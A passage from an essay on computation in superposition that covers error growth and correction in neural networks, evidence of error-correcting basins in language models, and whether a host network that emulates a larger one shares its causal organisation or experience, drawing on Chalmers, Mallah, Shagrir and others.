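Mallah makes a related point about continuous quantities. If we fill a cone with water and pour it into a cylinder, the height in the cylinder is proportional to the cube of the height in the cone. But if a mapping can relabel heights in any one-to-one way, pouring water from one cylinder into another also counts as computing cubes. Requiring the mapping to be linear better captures what the apparatus does, though Mallah thinks this requirement is unnecessary for computation in the classic sense.

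### Readable features that nothing uses

A linear read-off can recover features that a network doesn't use in its computation, such as the ANDs of pairs of inputs to a suitable random layer. Hänni and colleagues proved that random weights are enough to make these ANDs readable, as long as few inputs are on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the layer needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ neurons for an error of $\varepsilon$, about as many as the layer they designed to compute the ANDs.

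The weights come from a normal distribution, and the biases are zero. To read off "$x$ and $y$", we divide the neurons into two groups, according to whether their weights for $x$ and $y$ have the same sign or opposite signs. If the two weights have the same sign, they reinforce each other when both inputs are on. If they have opposite signs, they partly cancel. The read-off is the average activation of the same-sign group minus that of the opposite-sign group. For weights with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

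| Inputs that are on | Same-sign group | Opposite-sign group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| $x$ only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| one other input | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives 1 when the AND is true and 0 when it is false. With 10,000 neurons and two inputs on, the typical error is about 0.04, so we can read all 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 inputs from a layer that nobody designed or trained.

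A third active input reduces a true AND's reading to about 0.72, so no single scale works for every number of active inputs. The detailed theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all input vectors have nearly the same length. Without that assumption, the proof uses three layers instead of one.

Nothing in the random layer singles out any of these ANDs. If we choose a thousand of them, the layer appears to compute one circuit, and if we choose a different thousand, it appears to compute another. The weights are the same in both cases, and only our read-offs have changed. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why arbitrary XORs of concepts are readable in language models. (The XOR of two concepts is true when exactly one of them is, and it equals $x + y - 2xy$, so anyone who can read $x$, $y$ and their AND can read it too.)

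A readable feature is therefore a working part only if later steps depend on it. That dependence has to show up in something the experimenter does not choose, such as the network's actual outputs or the particular features its weights preserve, because otherwise it is too easy to find. Another version of the theorem allows the inputs themselves to be in superposition, so a second random layer should represent the ANDs of the first layer's ANDs. An experimenter could then turn on an AND in the first layer and find the expected changes in the second, for almost any small circuit she had in mind.

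The hand-built deep hosts meet this stricter requirement. Their weights combine the read-offs of the features in the emulated circuit, and their error-correcting layers restore those features one by one. The layers don't correct an AND that merely happens to be readable. The list of features is therefore in the host's weights as well as in the observer's mapping. This is a good reason to count these overlapping directions as parts, at least while few are active. The requirement goes beyond any condition that Chalmers or Mallah states, and nobody has yet turned it into a precise definition that excludes all the false cases.

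Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output. They consider this weak evidence that trained networks also correct errors. The experiments do not identify which features the model restores, so they cannot show which readable directions are working parts.

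## Does interference make it only an approximation?

An emulated network has to run for many steps, and each layer of the host passes its errors to the next. Whether interference spoils the emulation therefore depends less on the size of the error in one layer than on how later layers change it.

### How errors grow

A neuron that computes an AND from two read-offs can double their error. If each read-off is off by 0.01, the error can reach 0.02 after one layer and 0.64 after six, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1. Errors with random signs partly cancel, but the typical error still grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per layer and passes 1/2 after twelve layers.

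Sharing neurons makes this worse, because a shared neuron also picks up errors from features that are off. Hänni and colleagues warn that the error can grow exponentially with depth if their AND layers simply follow one another, so their deep host includes error-correction layers.

### Restoring the features

The correction layer's rounding works while the total error reaching a neuron is below the limit of 1/3, but breaks down quickly above it. Suppose a neuron collects 100 features, each with a read-off error of 0.01 and a random sign. The total error is typically $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$, which rounding removes completely. If the read-off errors are 0.05 instead, the total is typically 0.5, and rounding often fails.

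Below that limit, two runs with the same features on have identical activations after rounding, even if their incoming errors differ. The values read off from these activations are still not exactly 0 or 1, because the new directions overlap too. With $s$ features on and $d$ neurons, this error is about $\sqrt{s/d}$, ignoring logarithms. It depends only on which features are on, so errors from earlier layers do not carry over.

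The theorem for deep circuits relies on this. The circuit can have any fixed power of $m$ layers, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, and the host's width stays at about $m^{2/3}s^2$ neurons. The chance that the designer's random choice of weights fails at a given layer shrinks faster than any power of $1/m$, so the total chance of failure is negligible even over $m^{10}$ layers.

The correction layers also need many more neurons than the formula for the width suggests. Rounding one total to a whole number between −2 and 2 takes eight ReLUs, so the 900-neuron host for 1,000 features in the earlier example would need 7,200 ReLUs in each correction layer, far more than the circuit has features. With this correction, superposition saves neurons only in much larger networks. The construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* eliminates the error instead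 of shrinking it, so it also allows any depth.

### Small networks inside a larger one

In 2024, "Circuits in Superposition", a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extended the idea from logic gates to whole neural networks. The host contains many small networks, only a few of which receive an input at a time. Several host neurons stand in for each neuron of a small network, and the host averages them to recover its value. If a few of them give wrong values because another small network is using them, the average hardly changes. Apollo Research concluded that the number of small networks a host can run grows with its number of weights rather than neurons.

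The calculation was right for one layer but wrong for several. A researcher who checked it commented that she got the same noise for a single layer, but that the noise then grew too much from layer to layer. In August 2025, Apollo Research added a note to the post acknowledging mistakes in the mathematics and pointing to a corrected version.

The difficulty comes from the small networks that are switched off. Their activations are zero, but their weights are still part of the host, so any noise that reaches them passes through those weights into other networks. If the small networks have $T \times d$ neurons per layer in total and the host has $D$, the error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. With ten times as many emulated neurons as host neurons, the factor is 3.2, and an error of 0.01 reaches 1 after four layers.

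The corrected version uses the flat part of the ReLU to limit how noise spreads. A host neuron that serves only inactive networks receives a negative total input, so it outputs 0 unless noise pushes the total above zero. Otherwise, noise can spread only through the neurons that active networks use. In the construction, no two small networks share more than one host neuron for any of their own neurons, and the assignments are reshuffled at every layer so that the same networks don't keep interfering with each other. The squared error should then grow in proportion to depth instead of exponentially.

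In this construction, the most serious noise first appears in the second layer. It does not arise in networks with a single layer of neurons, including the trained ReLU networks described earlier. Their success at sharing neurons is therefore little evidence that training can produce a deep emulation.

The same researchers then built such a host by hand to test the correction. It had 1,000 neurons per layer and ran 557 small networks with four neurons per layer each, or 2,228 emulated neurons per layer. Each small network rotated a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by its own fixed angle, once per layer for five layers. It also carried an on-indicator, which was 1 if the network was active and 0 if it was not.

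An error of 1 or more in the vector meant that the read-off was no better than a guess. With one small network active at a time, the average error stayed below that level for four rotations. With two or three active, it did so for only three. The worst cases were much worse:

| Small networks active | Rotations for which all 557 beat a guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

For one active network, the researchers' formula predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but the actual error had reached the level of guessing. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. When noise does switch one on, that neuron lets through more noise, which switches on further neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure".

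The construction reportedly works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004, where $T$ is the number of small networks, $d$ is the number of neurons in each, and $D$ is the number of neurons in the host. The test host was above this limit, at 0.0089. A host of 1,000 neurons reaches the limit with 250 four-neuron networks, which have 1,000 neurons in total, so it can't run these networks in superposition without exceeding the limit. If the limit stays the same for larger hosts, a host of 10,000 neurons could run four-neuron networks with ten times as many neurons as its own, but nobody appears to have tested this.

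The host had no separate correction layers, partly because they would not have worked for the vectors. Rounding requires a fixed set of permitted values, and a vector that may point in any direction has no such set. The on-indicator has two permitted values, and a pair of ReLUs restores it at each layer by turning anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything above 0.75 into 1. The theorem of Hänni and colleagues likewise covers only features that are on or off, and they say real networks may well use continuous ones.

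One of the researchers also doubts that real models come near the theoretical limit. In very early results on GPT-2 small, he rarely found more separate pieces of circuitry than neurons in a layer. If that holds up, the network a language model emulates may not be much larger than the model itself.

### Signs of correction in language models

A network that corrects errors should ignore small disturbances and respond once they pass some limit. GPT-2 small ignores such disturbances within regions that researchers call *activation plateaus*. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures the width of a plateau by moving an activation step by step towards a random one and recording when a late layer has changed by more than a set amount.

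Plateaus alone are weak evidence that a network corrects interference from superposition, because a network with one neuron per feature might also benefit from ignoring small disturbances. Correcting interference has to be more selective, suppressing it while letting real features through. A network that does this should be more sensitive to a push along a feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of features.

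In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction on six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They found a candidate direction for gender, for instance, by averaging the differences in activations between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then turned an early layer's activations towards one such direction, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded how far they could turn them before a late layer responded strongly.

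The exponent $p$ summarises the results. If $p = 2$, only the overall size of a push matters, apart from some directions being more sensitive than others. A network of this kind can't single out more directions than it has dimensions, so it can't protect features in superposition. If $p$ is above 2, the network is specially sensitive to the candidate directions. The measured $p$ was about 2.3 for directions from sentence pairs, smaller but still above 2 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and about 2 for random directions.

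The effect is modest. If the network is equally sensitive to two directions, a push split equally between them must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a push along one of them to have the same effect. With $p = 2.3$, the split push must be 5 per cent larger. If the network compared each feature separately with a sharp threshold, the split push would have to be 41 per cent larger. The candidate directions may not be quite right, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. In a toy model with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that $p$ fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones. They also say that nobody can confirm or rule out this kind of correction in a language model without knowing its true features.

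Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined whole activations instead of single features. They drew a circle in activation space through two activations from ordinary text, ran every point on it through several layers, and measured how far neighbouring points moved apart. Points near either activation drew together relative to the rest of the circle, while a region between them stretched. Each activation therefore sat in its own *basin*, a region whose points the layers pull together. Artificial activations with similar statistics mostly shared a single basin. When they inserted artificial activations into Meta's Llama language model, later layers gradually processed them more like natural ones.

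Different basins can correspond to different behaviors. In one version of Llama, refusing and complying with a request had separate basins, and moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. This resembles a memory chip, where a small change in voltage leaves the stored bit unchanged and a large one flips it. But a basin around a whole activation does not show that the model restores each feature in that activation. Finlayson and colleagues give good evidence that language models correct errors of some kind, but the evidence that they correct each feature individually still rests on exponents slightly above 2.

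### Measuring how close the match is

Exact causal abstraction holds only if interventions on the host and on the emulated network have matching effects. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) makes it a matter of degree. One chooses a distance between states of the simpler model, carries out corresponding interventions on both models, and translates the detailed model's result into the simpler model's terms. If the two results are never more than $\alpha$ apart, the simpler model is an approximate abstraction to within $\alpha$. This measures the worst case, whereas interchange intervention accuracy averages over swaps and counts every disagreement equally.

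The verdict can depend on the choice between them. In the earlier example, a layer of 10,000 neurons computes the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs. We intervene by switching on two inputs by hand and leaving the rest off, which gives 499,500 patterns. On each pattern, we round all 499,500 read-offs to 0 or 1 and compare them with the correct ANDs.

In that example, there were about 60 unlucky combinations in which a third input connects to at least half of the neurons that a pair shares. Each combination causes two wrong answers, one for each member of the pair that could be on together with the third input. That makes about 120 wrong answers out of $499{,}500^2$, or 250 billion. Here are two ways to turn them into a distance:

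| Distance between the two results | Average over patterns | Worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| share of gates that are wrong | about 5 in 10 billion | a few in a million |
| 0 if every gate is right, 1 otherwise | about 1 in 4,000 | 1 |

The match is almost perfect by the first measure, but in the worst case it is as bad as possible by the second. Without rounding, no pattern would match exactly, because ordinary interference shifts some of the values read off.

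The choice of inputs matters as much. With eleven inputs on instead of two, about 1 per cent of the gates are wrong, and practically every pattern contains a mistake. Sampling can also hide failures. Someone who tested 1,000 random patterns with two inputs on would have a 79 per cent chance of finding no mistakes and reporting 100 per cent accuracy.

Averages are especially misleading when a layer has a huge number of gates. Li and colleagues show that a layer can have an expected share of wrong gates below $10^{-21}$ and still get at least one gate wrong on most inputs. They recommend that anyone who claims a trained layer computes in superposition say which standard it meets.

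A wrong gate has no effect if the emulated circuit ignores its output in the current state, but otherwise it may change the rest of the computation entirely. Accuracy in each layer is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy over a long run. The second row of the table is safer for a deep host, because a layer with every gate right passes on a completely correct state. Even then, if each of 100 layers independently had a 1 in 4,000 chance of a mistake, about 2.5 per cent of runs would contain one.

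### What a noisy host implements

No general threshold for $\alpha$ separates implementation from failure. How the errors develop over time is more informative, and which description fits the host depends on the kind of error.

The case for exact implementation is strongest when the host removes its errors at every step, as a digital chip does. A chip's states are ranges of voltage, and we can describe the deep host of Hänni and colleagues in the same way, giving each feature the value "above 1/2" or "below 1/2". This description defines an automaton that ignores small differences between the host's activations. On sparse states, apart from any exceptional inputs, the host follows the automaton's rules exactly. Interference changes the read-offs but not which state comes next, so it would be a mistake to call the host an approximation of this automaton.

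Ignoring small differences can turn an approximate match into an exact one only if the current coarse state determines the next one. Suppose that a feature is an angle, that we record only which quarter of the circle it lies in, and that the network adds 30 degrees at each step. An angle of 10 degrees moves to 40 and stays in the first quarter, while an angle of 80 moves to 110 and enters the second. The first quarter therefore has two possible successors, so the quarters don't form a deterministic automaton. Finer divisions can fix this for particular angles, but noise will still push some values across the boundaries, so the method doesn't generally work for continuous features.

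Another option is to build the errors into the rules. A *probabilistic automaton* assigns a probability to each possible next state. Under its rules, an AND gate with only one input on might output 0 with probability 0.999 and 1 with probability 0.001, and a host could implement this exactly. But this model fits interference poorly because the host's weights and inputs determine every error, so a set of active features that makes a gate fail once will do so every time. The model is better suited to hardware whose faults vary randomly from run to run.

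One could still obtain probabilities by averaging over the other features, but those probabilities would change with the inputs. With the same weights, the AND gates above almost never fail when two inputs are on and often fail when eleven are. The noise in the rotation test is the best candidate for a probabilistic description, because it comes from many small sources and the reshuffling makes it less alike from one layer to the next. Even there, the probabilities would reflect an observer's ignorance of the details, not chance in the host.

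A host that makes rare but complete mistakes, like the 120 wrong ANDs, is comparable to a calculator that gives one wrong answer in a billion, which is still a calculator. Piccinini (2015), in *Physical Computation*, uses the term *miscomputation* for cases where a system whose function is to produce one output for a given input produces another. On his account, having a function is part of what makes something a computing system, and a system can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform. The host could therefore implement the emulated network while occasionally getting a step wrong. Such an error need not ruin the rest of the run. If the wrong state is also sparse, the next layer applies the correct rule to it, just as a chip carries on normally after a stray particle flips one of its bits.

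We can call something a mistake only if we know what the host was supposed to do. For a hand-built host, the designer's circuit specifies this. Training gives a language model a standard for its outputs, but nobody specified its intermediate features. Dewhurst (2018), in *Computing Mechanisms Without Proper Functions*, objects to Piccinini's reliance on proper functions, which determine what a mechanism is supposed to do. He argues that a mechanism has the function of computing only relative to an explanatory perspective, though its physical structure limits which perspectives are available.

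If Dewhurst is right, the idea of miscomputation can't show that the host implements the larger network. A gate that outputs 1 instead of 0 is wrong relative to the emulated network, but not relative to the host's own smaller network, where every neuron has done exactly what its weights require. The output therefore counts as an error only if someone has already chosen the larger network as the standard. Piccinini's view helps most where that standard has an independent source, such as a designer, and where failures are rare, since it is hard to say that a gate usually performs its function if it fails on half of its inputs.

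If errors accumulate until the host and the emulated network diverge, the host only resembles that network. A good weather model tracks the real atmosphere for several days before drifting away, and nobody concludes that it was an atmosphere for those days. The rotation host behaved similarly. Its read-offs followed the small networks for a few steps, but by the fifth rotation they were no better than guesses. One could argue that the host implemented the first few steps, which is fair if the emulated network only has to perform those steps. The argument is less convincing for a process that is meant to continue, because the host has no way to correct its drift.

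These descriptions can also apply to different parts of the same host. As long as the noise stays below the threshold, the rotation host restores its on-indicators exactly while its vectors drift. It then implements the part of the larger network that determines which small networks are active, but only approximates what those networks compute. A language model that restores some of its features and lets others drift would likewise implement part of its larger network and approximate the rest.

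## If the host implements both networks, which one counts?

Any host network implements an automaton whose components are its own neurons. If a hand-built host also implements the larger network on sparse states, it has two organisations at once. Anyone who thinks minds depend on organisation then has to decide whether both matter or only one.

### One system, many automata

Chalmers expects almost every physical system to implement more than one automaton. Everything implements a trivial CSA with a single state, and a brain probably implements many different ones, depending on which part we consider and in how much detail. We can choose which automaton to talk about, but that doesn't change which ones the system implements. Mallah compares this to an object that one person correctly calls round and another correctly calls rubber.

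Chalmers also considers a powerful future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once, each sufficient for a mind. He would expect two minds, so it would be a mistake to ask about *the* mind of that computer. He suggests instead ascribing mental properties to a pair made up of a system and one CSA that it implements.

In superposition, the host and its own network would form one pair, and the host and the emulated network another. Chalmers was not considering this case, and his proposal does not determine which pairs have minds. We would have to check whether each automaton is of a kind that suffices for a mind. If a host of ten thousand neurons emulates a million units, both automata could qualify, or only one, or neither. The proposal also does not determine when two pairs are two minds rather than one mind described twice, which seems to depend on how the two automata share the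 machine.

### Ways of sharing a machine

Two AI programs running side by side share a processor but keep their data apart. If we delete one, the other carries on.

One program can also run on another, as when an interpreter carries out another program's instructions. Chalmers treats John Searle's Chinese room similarly. In it, a person who knows no Chinese simulates a Chinese-speaking program by following written rules. Chalmers finds two causal organisations in the room, one among the person's neurons and one among the marks on paper, and he expects a mind to go with each. Although the person keeps the marks changing, the marks still have their own pattern of how one arrangement would lead to another.

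Finally, two automata can share every physical part, so that they differ only in how we group the states of those parts.

Superposition resembles both of the last two cases. The host network carries out the emulated one, as an interpreter carries out a program, but the emulated network's features exist only as patterns in the host's neurons. An interpreter also stays the same whichever program it runs, whereas we can't remove the emulated network without changing the host, because the emulated wiring is in the host's weights.

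The states of the two networks are also closely linked. In the deep host of Hänni and colleagues, the list of active features fixes every neuron's rounded activation after a correction layer, and the activations fix the list. If we consider only these states and ignore how they divide into parts, the two networks are the same automaton under different names. The difference is in the parts: 900 neurons with five possible values each, or 1,000 features with two. (The host's own automaton also covers activations that match no sparse pattern. It has $5^{900}$ states, or about $10^{629}$, compared with 166,667,501 sparse ones.)

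A host can also emulate several networks that are fairly independent of one another. The rotation host in the previous section ran 557 small networks on shared neurons, and an experimenter could switch any of them on without the others. If such networks were complex enough to have minds, the number of minds could depend on which organisation counts. The emulated organisations might support several minds, while the host's own organisation might support one.

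### Implementation through a virtual machine

According to Mallah's *simulation principle*, if a physical system implements one computation, it also implements any computation that the first one implements. He calls the first computation a virtual machine. It implements another computation if the usual conditions for implementation hold when we treat its formal states as physical states and its rules as laws of physics.

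The host network is usually itself a program running on digital chips, which store its activations as numbers in memory. A critic therefore can't dismiss the emulated network just because it runs on top of another computation, since the same objection would rule out the host network and leave only the chip.

But the simulation principle cannot show that the host network implements the emulated one. It applies to a chain of systems only if each already implements the next, and Mallah applies his independence rules at every step. Overlapping features are therefore as much of a problem for a host that is a program as for one made of physical neurons.

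A chain of links can fail even when each link looks sound. Suppose a machine has a single line of bits, exactly one of which is on. We relabel the line as a square grid, which leaves the bits as independent as before. A further computation then treats the row number and column number of the active bit as two separate components. In the original machine, both numbers depend on the bit's position in the line, so they are not independent. Mallah blocks this by requiring any labels that help establish independence to come from the underlying system.

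He then makes an exception for structure that comes from the transition rules. If the wires connect each bit to its neighbours in a grid, the grid is real, however tangled the wires are. Once he allows this exception, the simulation principle no longer holds automatically, so he has to add it as a rule.

This exception may help the case for superposition, since the emulated network's structure also comes from the host's transition rules. But it isn't decisive, because the bits in Mallah's example are already independent and the rules determine only their arrangement, while for superposed features the rules must also supply the parts.

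### Does the simpler automaton count?

In his paper on Putnam's rock, Chalmers describes another principle, labelled (++), as plausible. It applies when a cognitive system implements two FSAs, A and B, each sufficient to produce the system's behaviour, and A implements B. According to (++), the system's cognitive properties come from B, and A's extra structure is irrelevant detail.

At first sight, (++) favours the emulated network. On sparse states, the host's own automaton implements the emulated one, and either is enough to produce the outputs. The emulated network has more units, but it is the simpler automaton in the relevant sense, because it leaves out the host's many states that match no sparse pattern. (If interference changes the outputs, (++) does not apply, since the emulated network is then not enough to produce what the host does.)

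However, Chalmers uses the principle to raise a problem. By a standard theorem, any two FSAs with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler FSA that also has this behaviour. We find it by merging states that could never lead to different outputs.

After its first step, the circuit for "$x$ and ($y$ or $z$)" holds the value of $x$ and the value of "$y$ or $z$", which makes four possible states. One state leads to an output of 1 and the other three lead to 0, so we merge those three. This gives a simpler machine with two states at this stage, "will output 1" and "will output 0", and no part for "$y$ or $z$". If (++) selects the emulated network over the host's own, it also selects this machine over the emulated network.

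The same reasoning applies to any two systems that behave alike. If their cognitive properties come from FSAs, (++) implies that those properties come from a shared minimal FSA, so the systems must be mentally the same, however different they are inside. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that mental states are only dispositions to behave. Chalmers concludes that a functionalist who wants to avoid this must reject either (++) or the idea that FSAs are the basis of cognition.

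He himself bases cognition on CSAs. But (++) is not safe to use for CSAs either, because an FSA is just a CSA with a single component. If we extend the principle to all CSAs, the minimal machine is still among the candidates and is still the one that counts. A defender would have to exclude automata that have lost the structure a mind needs. But then we would need to know which structure that is before we could apply the principle, and we wanted to use the principle to find that out.

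### One circuit, two computations

Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata. The strongest challenge to this view comes from systems in which the automata share every part. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes two electronic gates, P and S, that respond to three voltage ranges: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10).

| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
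|---|---|---|
| both low | low | low |
| one low, the other middle or high | middle | low |
| neither low, at least one middle | middle | middle |
| both high | high | high |

If only high voltages count as 1, both P and S are AND gates. If middle voltages also count as 1, P becomes an OR gate and S remains an AND gate. We must use the same rule for every gate, but we can connect the gates so that the circuit has a different design under each rule. For example, the series S-P-S-P computes AND-AND-AND-AND under the first rule and AND-OR-AND-OR under the second. Both rules, unlike the labelling of Putnam's rock, give the right answer for every possible input.

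Shagrir argues that with enough gates of this kind, one could build a system that implements two different automata of equal size, each complex enough for a mind. Alternatively, the system could implement the same automaton twice, in different states. For example, with 3 volts on both inputs, gate S has inputs 0 and 0 and output 0 under one rule, and inputs 1 and 1 and output 1 under the other. If computation is enough for experience, he says, such a system might have one mind that sees a wholly red ball and another that sees a wholly blue one, neither aware of the other.

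He does not claim to have a proof that the method extends this far, and three ranges are not enough for it. For example, no NOT gate could work under both rules. A middle input counts as 0 under the first rule, so the output must be high, but it counts as 1 under the second, so the output must also be low.

A fourth range removes the difficulty. If the ranges are numbered from 0 to 3, ranges 2 and 3 can count as 1 for one automaton, while ranges 1 and 3 count as 1 for the other. Each wire then carries two bits that can vary independently, and a suitable gate can compute any two functions at once. Shagrir allows for gates with more than three stable levels, though he doesn't work out this case. This version is less strange than the original because it comes close to running two programs side by side, with one bit for each on every wire.

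Tying the mind to the most detailed automaton would exclude the extra ones, but Shagrir argues that this would be ad hoc. Shagrir is discussing a theory by the philosopher Matthias Scheutz, in which a system has a *characteristic automaton* that captures its whole causal structure relative to a given physical theory. For gate P, this would be the gate with three values. If minds were linked only to characteristic automata, a person would lose her mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. For superposition, the rule would not favour the host network either, at least when the host is a program, because the characteristic automaton relative to circuit theory would belong to the chip.

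### Too many minds

Shagrir challenges the *computational sufficiency thesis*, Chalmers's claim that the right computational structure is enough for a mind. In a companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), he raises three objections based on systems with two minds.

One problem with the additional minds concerns knowledge, because they would be deluded and would have no effect on behaviour. For example, we could connect the last gate to an arm that moves only at high voltages. At 3 volts, the automaton that counts middle voltages as 1 would have issued the command to move, but the arm would stay still. A mind based on that automaton would be wrong about what its body was doing.

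He also objects that the thesis undermines the idea that the mental depends on the physical, because a single physical state would go with both seeing red and seeing blue. Chalmers's pairs answer part of this objection, since the physical state could still fix which experience goes with each automaton. But the brain's physical state alone would no longer determine a single experience.

The remaining objection is that the thesis could no longer serve as a foundation for the computational science of the mind. Presumably this is because a scientist who found two equally complex computations in one brain would need something besides computation to determine which one explained the person's thoughts.

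Chalmers had already accepted the possibility in 1996, when he wrote that one "physical hunk of matter can be associated with more than one mind". Shagrir cannot refute this position on grounds of consistency alone, so his objections have to show that its consequences are unacceptable. The charge of delusion seems to me the hardest to answer.

In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) generalise Putnam's relabelling of the rock. They argue that physics allows infinitely many groupings of a system's states and that none is physically privileged, so what a process computes depends on the grouping. Chalmers's strong conditionals exclude most of the resulting computations, but Hemmo and Shenker need only a modest version of their theorem, that some systems complex enough to compute carry out more than one computation at once.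 They cite Shagrir's gates, among other examples.

They call the consequence the *many-minds problem*. If each computation comes with its own mind, one brain could have several whole minds, although we each seem to have only one. They see no difficulty in different parts of a brain computing different things. But seeming to have one mind is weak evidence of having only one, because if several minds shared a brain without being aware of one another, each would seem to itself to be the only one.

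Hemmo and Shenker argue that letting the surroundings determine which network counts, as the arm did above, leads to a regress. The surroundings are also a physical system with many groupings, and different properties of the surroundings interact with different properties of the brain. Something else would have to determine which interaction matters. They stop the regress by identifying each kind of mental state with a particular physical property of the brain. On that view, neither the host's organisation nor the emulated network's matters in itself. A chip would have a given mental state only if it had the right physical property, and describing its activity as a computation would be a matter of convenience.

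Some of the supposed extra minds come only from renaming. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The positions can be labelled true or false in eight ways, and each labelling makes the device a different logic gate. Stoica concludes that if a computer had a mind, it would have many at once. But swapping two positions' names does not change which position causes which. If minds depend on causal organisation, the eight labellings give no reason to expect eight minds. Shagrir's rules do more than rename, because they group the voltages differently.

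### What superposition changes

In Shagrir's circuit, neither automaton's state determines the other's. For example, a wire that carries 0 under the stricter rule may carry 0 or 1 under the looser one. In the hand-built host, however, the encoding makes each network's state determine the other's.

In discussing how to count the implementations in a system, Mallah considers calling them independent if we could choose their starting states in any combination. Two programs running side by side pass this test, and so does the repaired version of Shagrir's circuit. The host and emulated networks fail it, because setting the features also sets the neurons. Mallah offers the test only as a possibility, but it gives some reason not to count the two networks as two minds merely because both descriptions are true.

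The charge of delusion is also weaker here, because both networks lead to the same outputs and a feature affects those outputs through the host's weights. If the emulated network computes a command to move an arm, the arm moves. Connecting the host to an arm therefore could not establish which network counts, though it might in Shagrir's case.

The emulated network can also explain the host's behaviour. We can use it to say that an output came on because two particular features were on, and to predict what would have happened if one of them had been off. The host's own network explains the same output in terms of hundreds of activations, and it also explains the mistakes. When a third feature wrongly turns on an AND gate, we have to look at the neurons that the features share to see why.

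The host's neurons explain everything the emulated network explains and more, so a defender of the host's organisation could argue that the emulated network is redundant. But if a more complete explanation always displaced a less complete one, the host's own network would be redundant too, because the chip explains still more, including errors caused by a faulty transistor.

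## Would experience follow the emulated organisation?

Explanation alone does not favour either organisation, so the answer depends on which facts about a system matter to experience. Theories of consciousness disagree about that. To compare them, we can return to the version of the emulated network that has a separate physical unit for every feature. This *copy* has a million units, the host has ten thousand neurons, and both give the same outputs on sparse inputs. We assume that the copy is conscious, since otherwise it has no experience for the host to share. If experience follows the emulated organisation, the host has the same experiences as the copy. None of the authors below discusses such a pair, so the conclusions about it are inferred from their views.

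### Same organisation, same experience

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues for *organisational invariance*, the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences whenever they are in corresponding states, whatever their components are made of. A CSA describes this kind of organisation.

The principle doesn't imply that systems with different organisations have different experiences. A host that lacked the copy's organisation might still have the same experiences as the copy for some other reason.

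Chalmers uses "fine-grained" to mean detailed enough to determine what a system is able and disposed to do. The host and the copy would respond differently to an input that produced a dense state, so their dispositions differ even if no such input ever arrives. They therefore don't share a fine-grained organisation in his sense. This problem doesn't arise if the circuit's own rules keep activity sparse on every possible input. The principle then implies that the host has the same experiences as the copy, provided that overlapping directions count as components.

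### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers supports the principle with a thought experiment about *fading qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Suppose a silicon duplicate with exactly the same organisation as a person had no experience. Surgeons could turn the person into the duplicate by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that do the same local job. The person's experience would have to disappear at some point during the replacement.

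If experience disappears all at once as neurons are replaced, then replacing a single neuron removes a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back restores it. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. If experience fades gradually, there is a person partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only faint pink and murky brown. He is wrong about nearly everything he feels, even though he reasons as well as anyone else. People who deny their own blindness make similar mistakes, but their reasoning is impaired. Chalmers concludes that the duplicate is most probably conscious.

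His *dancing qualia* argument concerns what kind of experience the duplicate has. If the duplicate saw blue where the person saw red, then somewhere in the series two systems would differ noticeably in experience but in at most a tenth of their parts. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue and back, but the person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention.

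Searle suggested that Joe might notice the change, and listen in horror as his own voice described colours he could no longer see. Chalmers replies that the system could not have such a thought, because its organisation is unchanged and nothing in it could correspond to the horror.

Harnad raises a different objection in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*. The argument assumes that behaviour stays the same, so nobody can report a change in feeling. On his view, this shows only that the person can't tell whether the feeling has changed, and it could still come and go.

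Mallah offers his "partial-brain argument" as a general answer to arguments from neural replacement. In his thought experiment, someone removes a brain piece by piece while a device feeds the remaining pieces the signals that the missing ones would have sent. The remaining pieces work as before, until no brain is left. Experience must then have dwindled or stopped without the remaining parts registering it. If that can happen when parts are removed, it is harder to insist that it can't happen when chips replace them.

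### Merging parts instead of swapping them

Chalmers's series replaces each part with another that does the same job, so the number of parts never changes. Turning the copy into the host would reduce a million parts to ten thousand. In his earlier paper on computation and cognition, Chalmers lists changes that preserve a system's causal organisation: moving it, stretching it, replacing small parts with equivalent ones, and replacing the links between them. He doesn't list merging parts. He also includes any other change that doesn't alter the pattern of interaction among the parts, but whether superposition alters that pattern is the question at issue.

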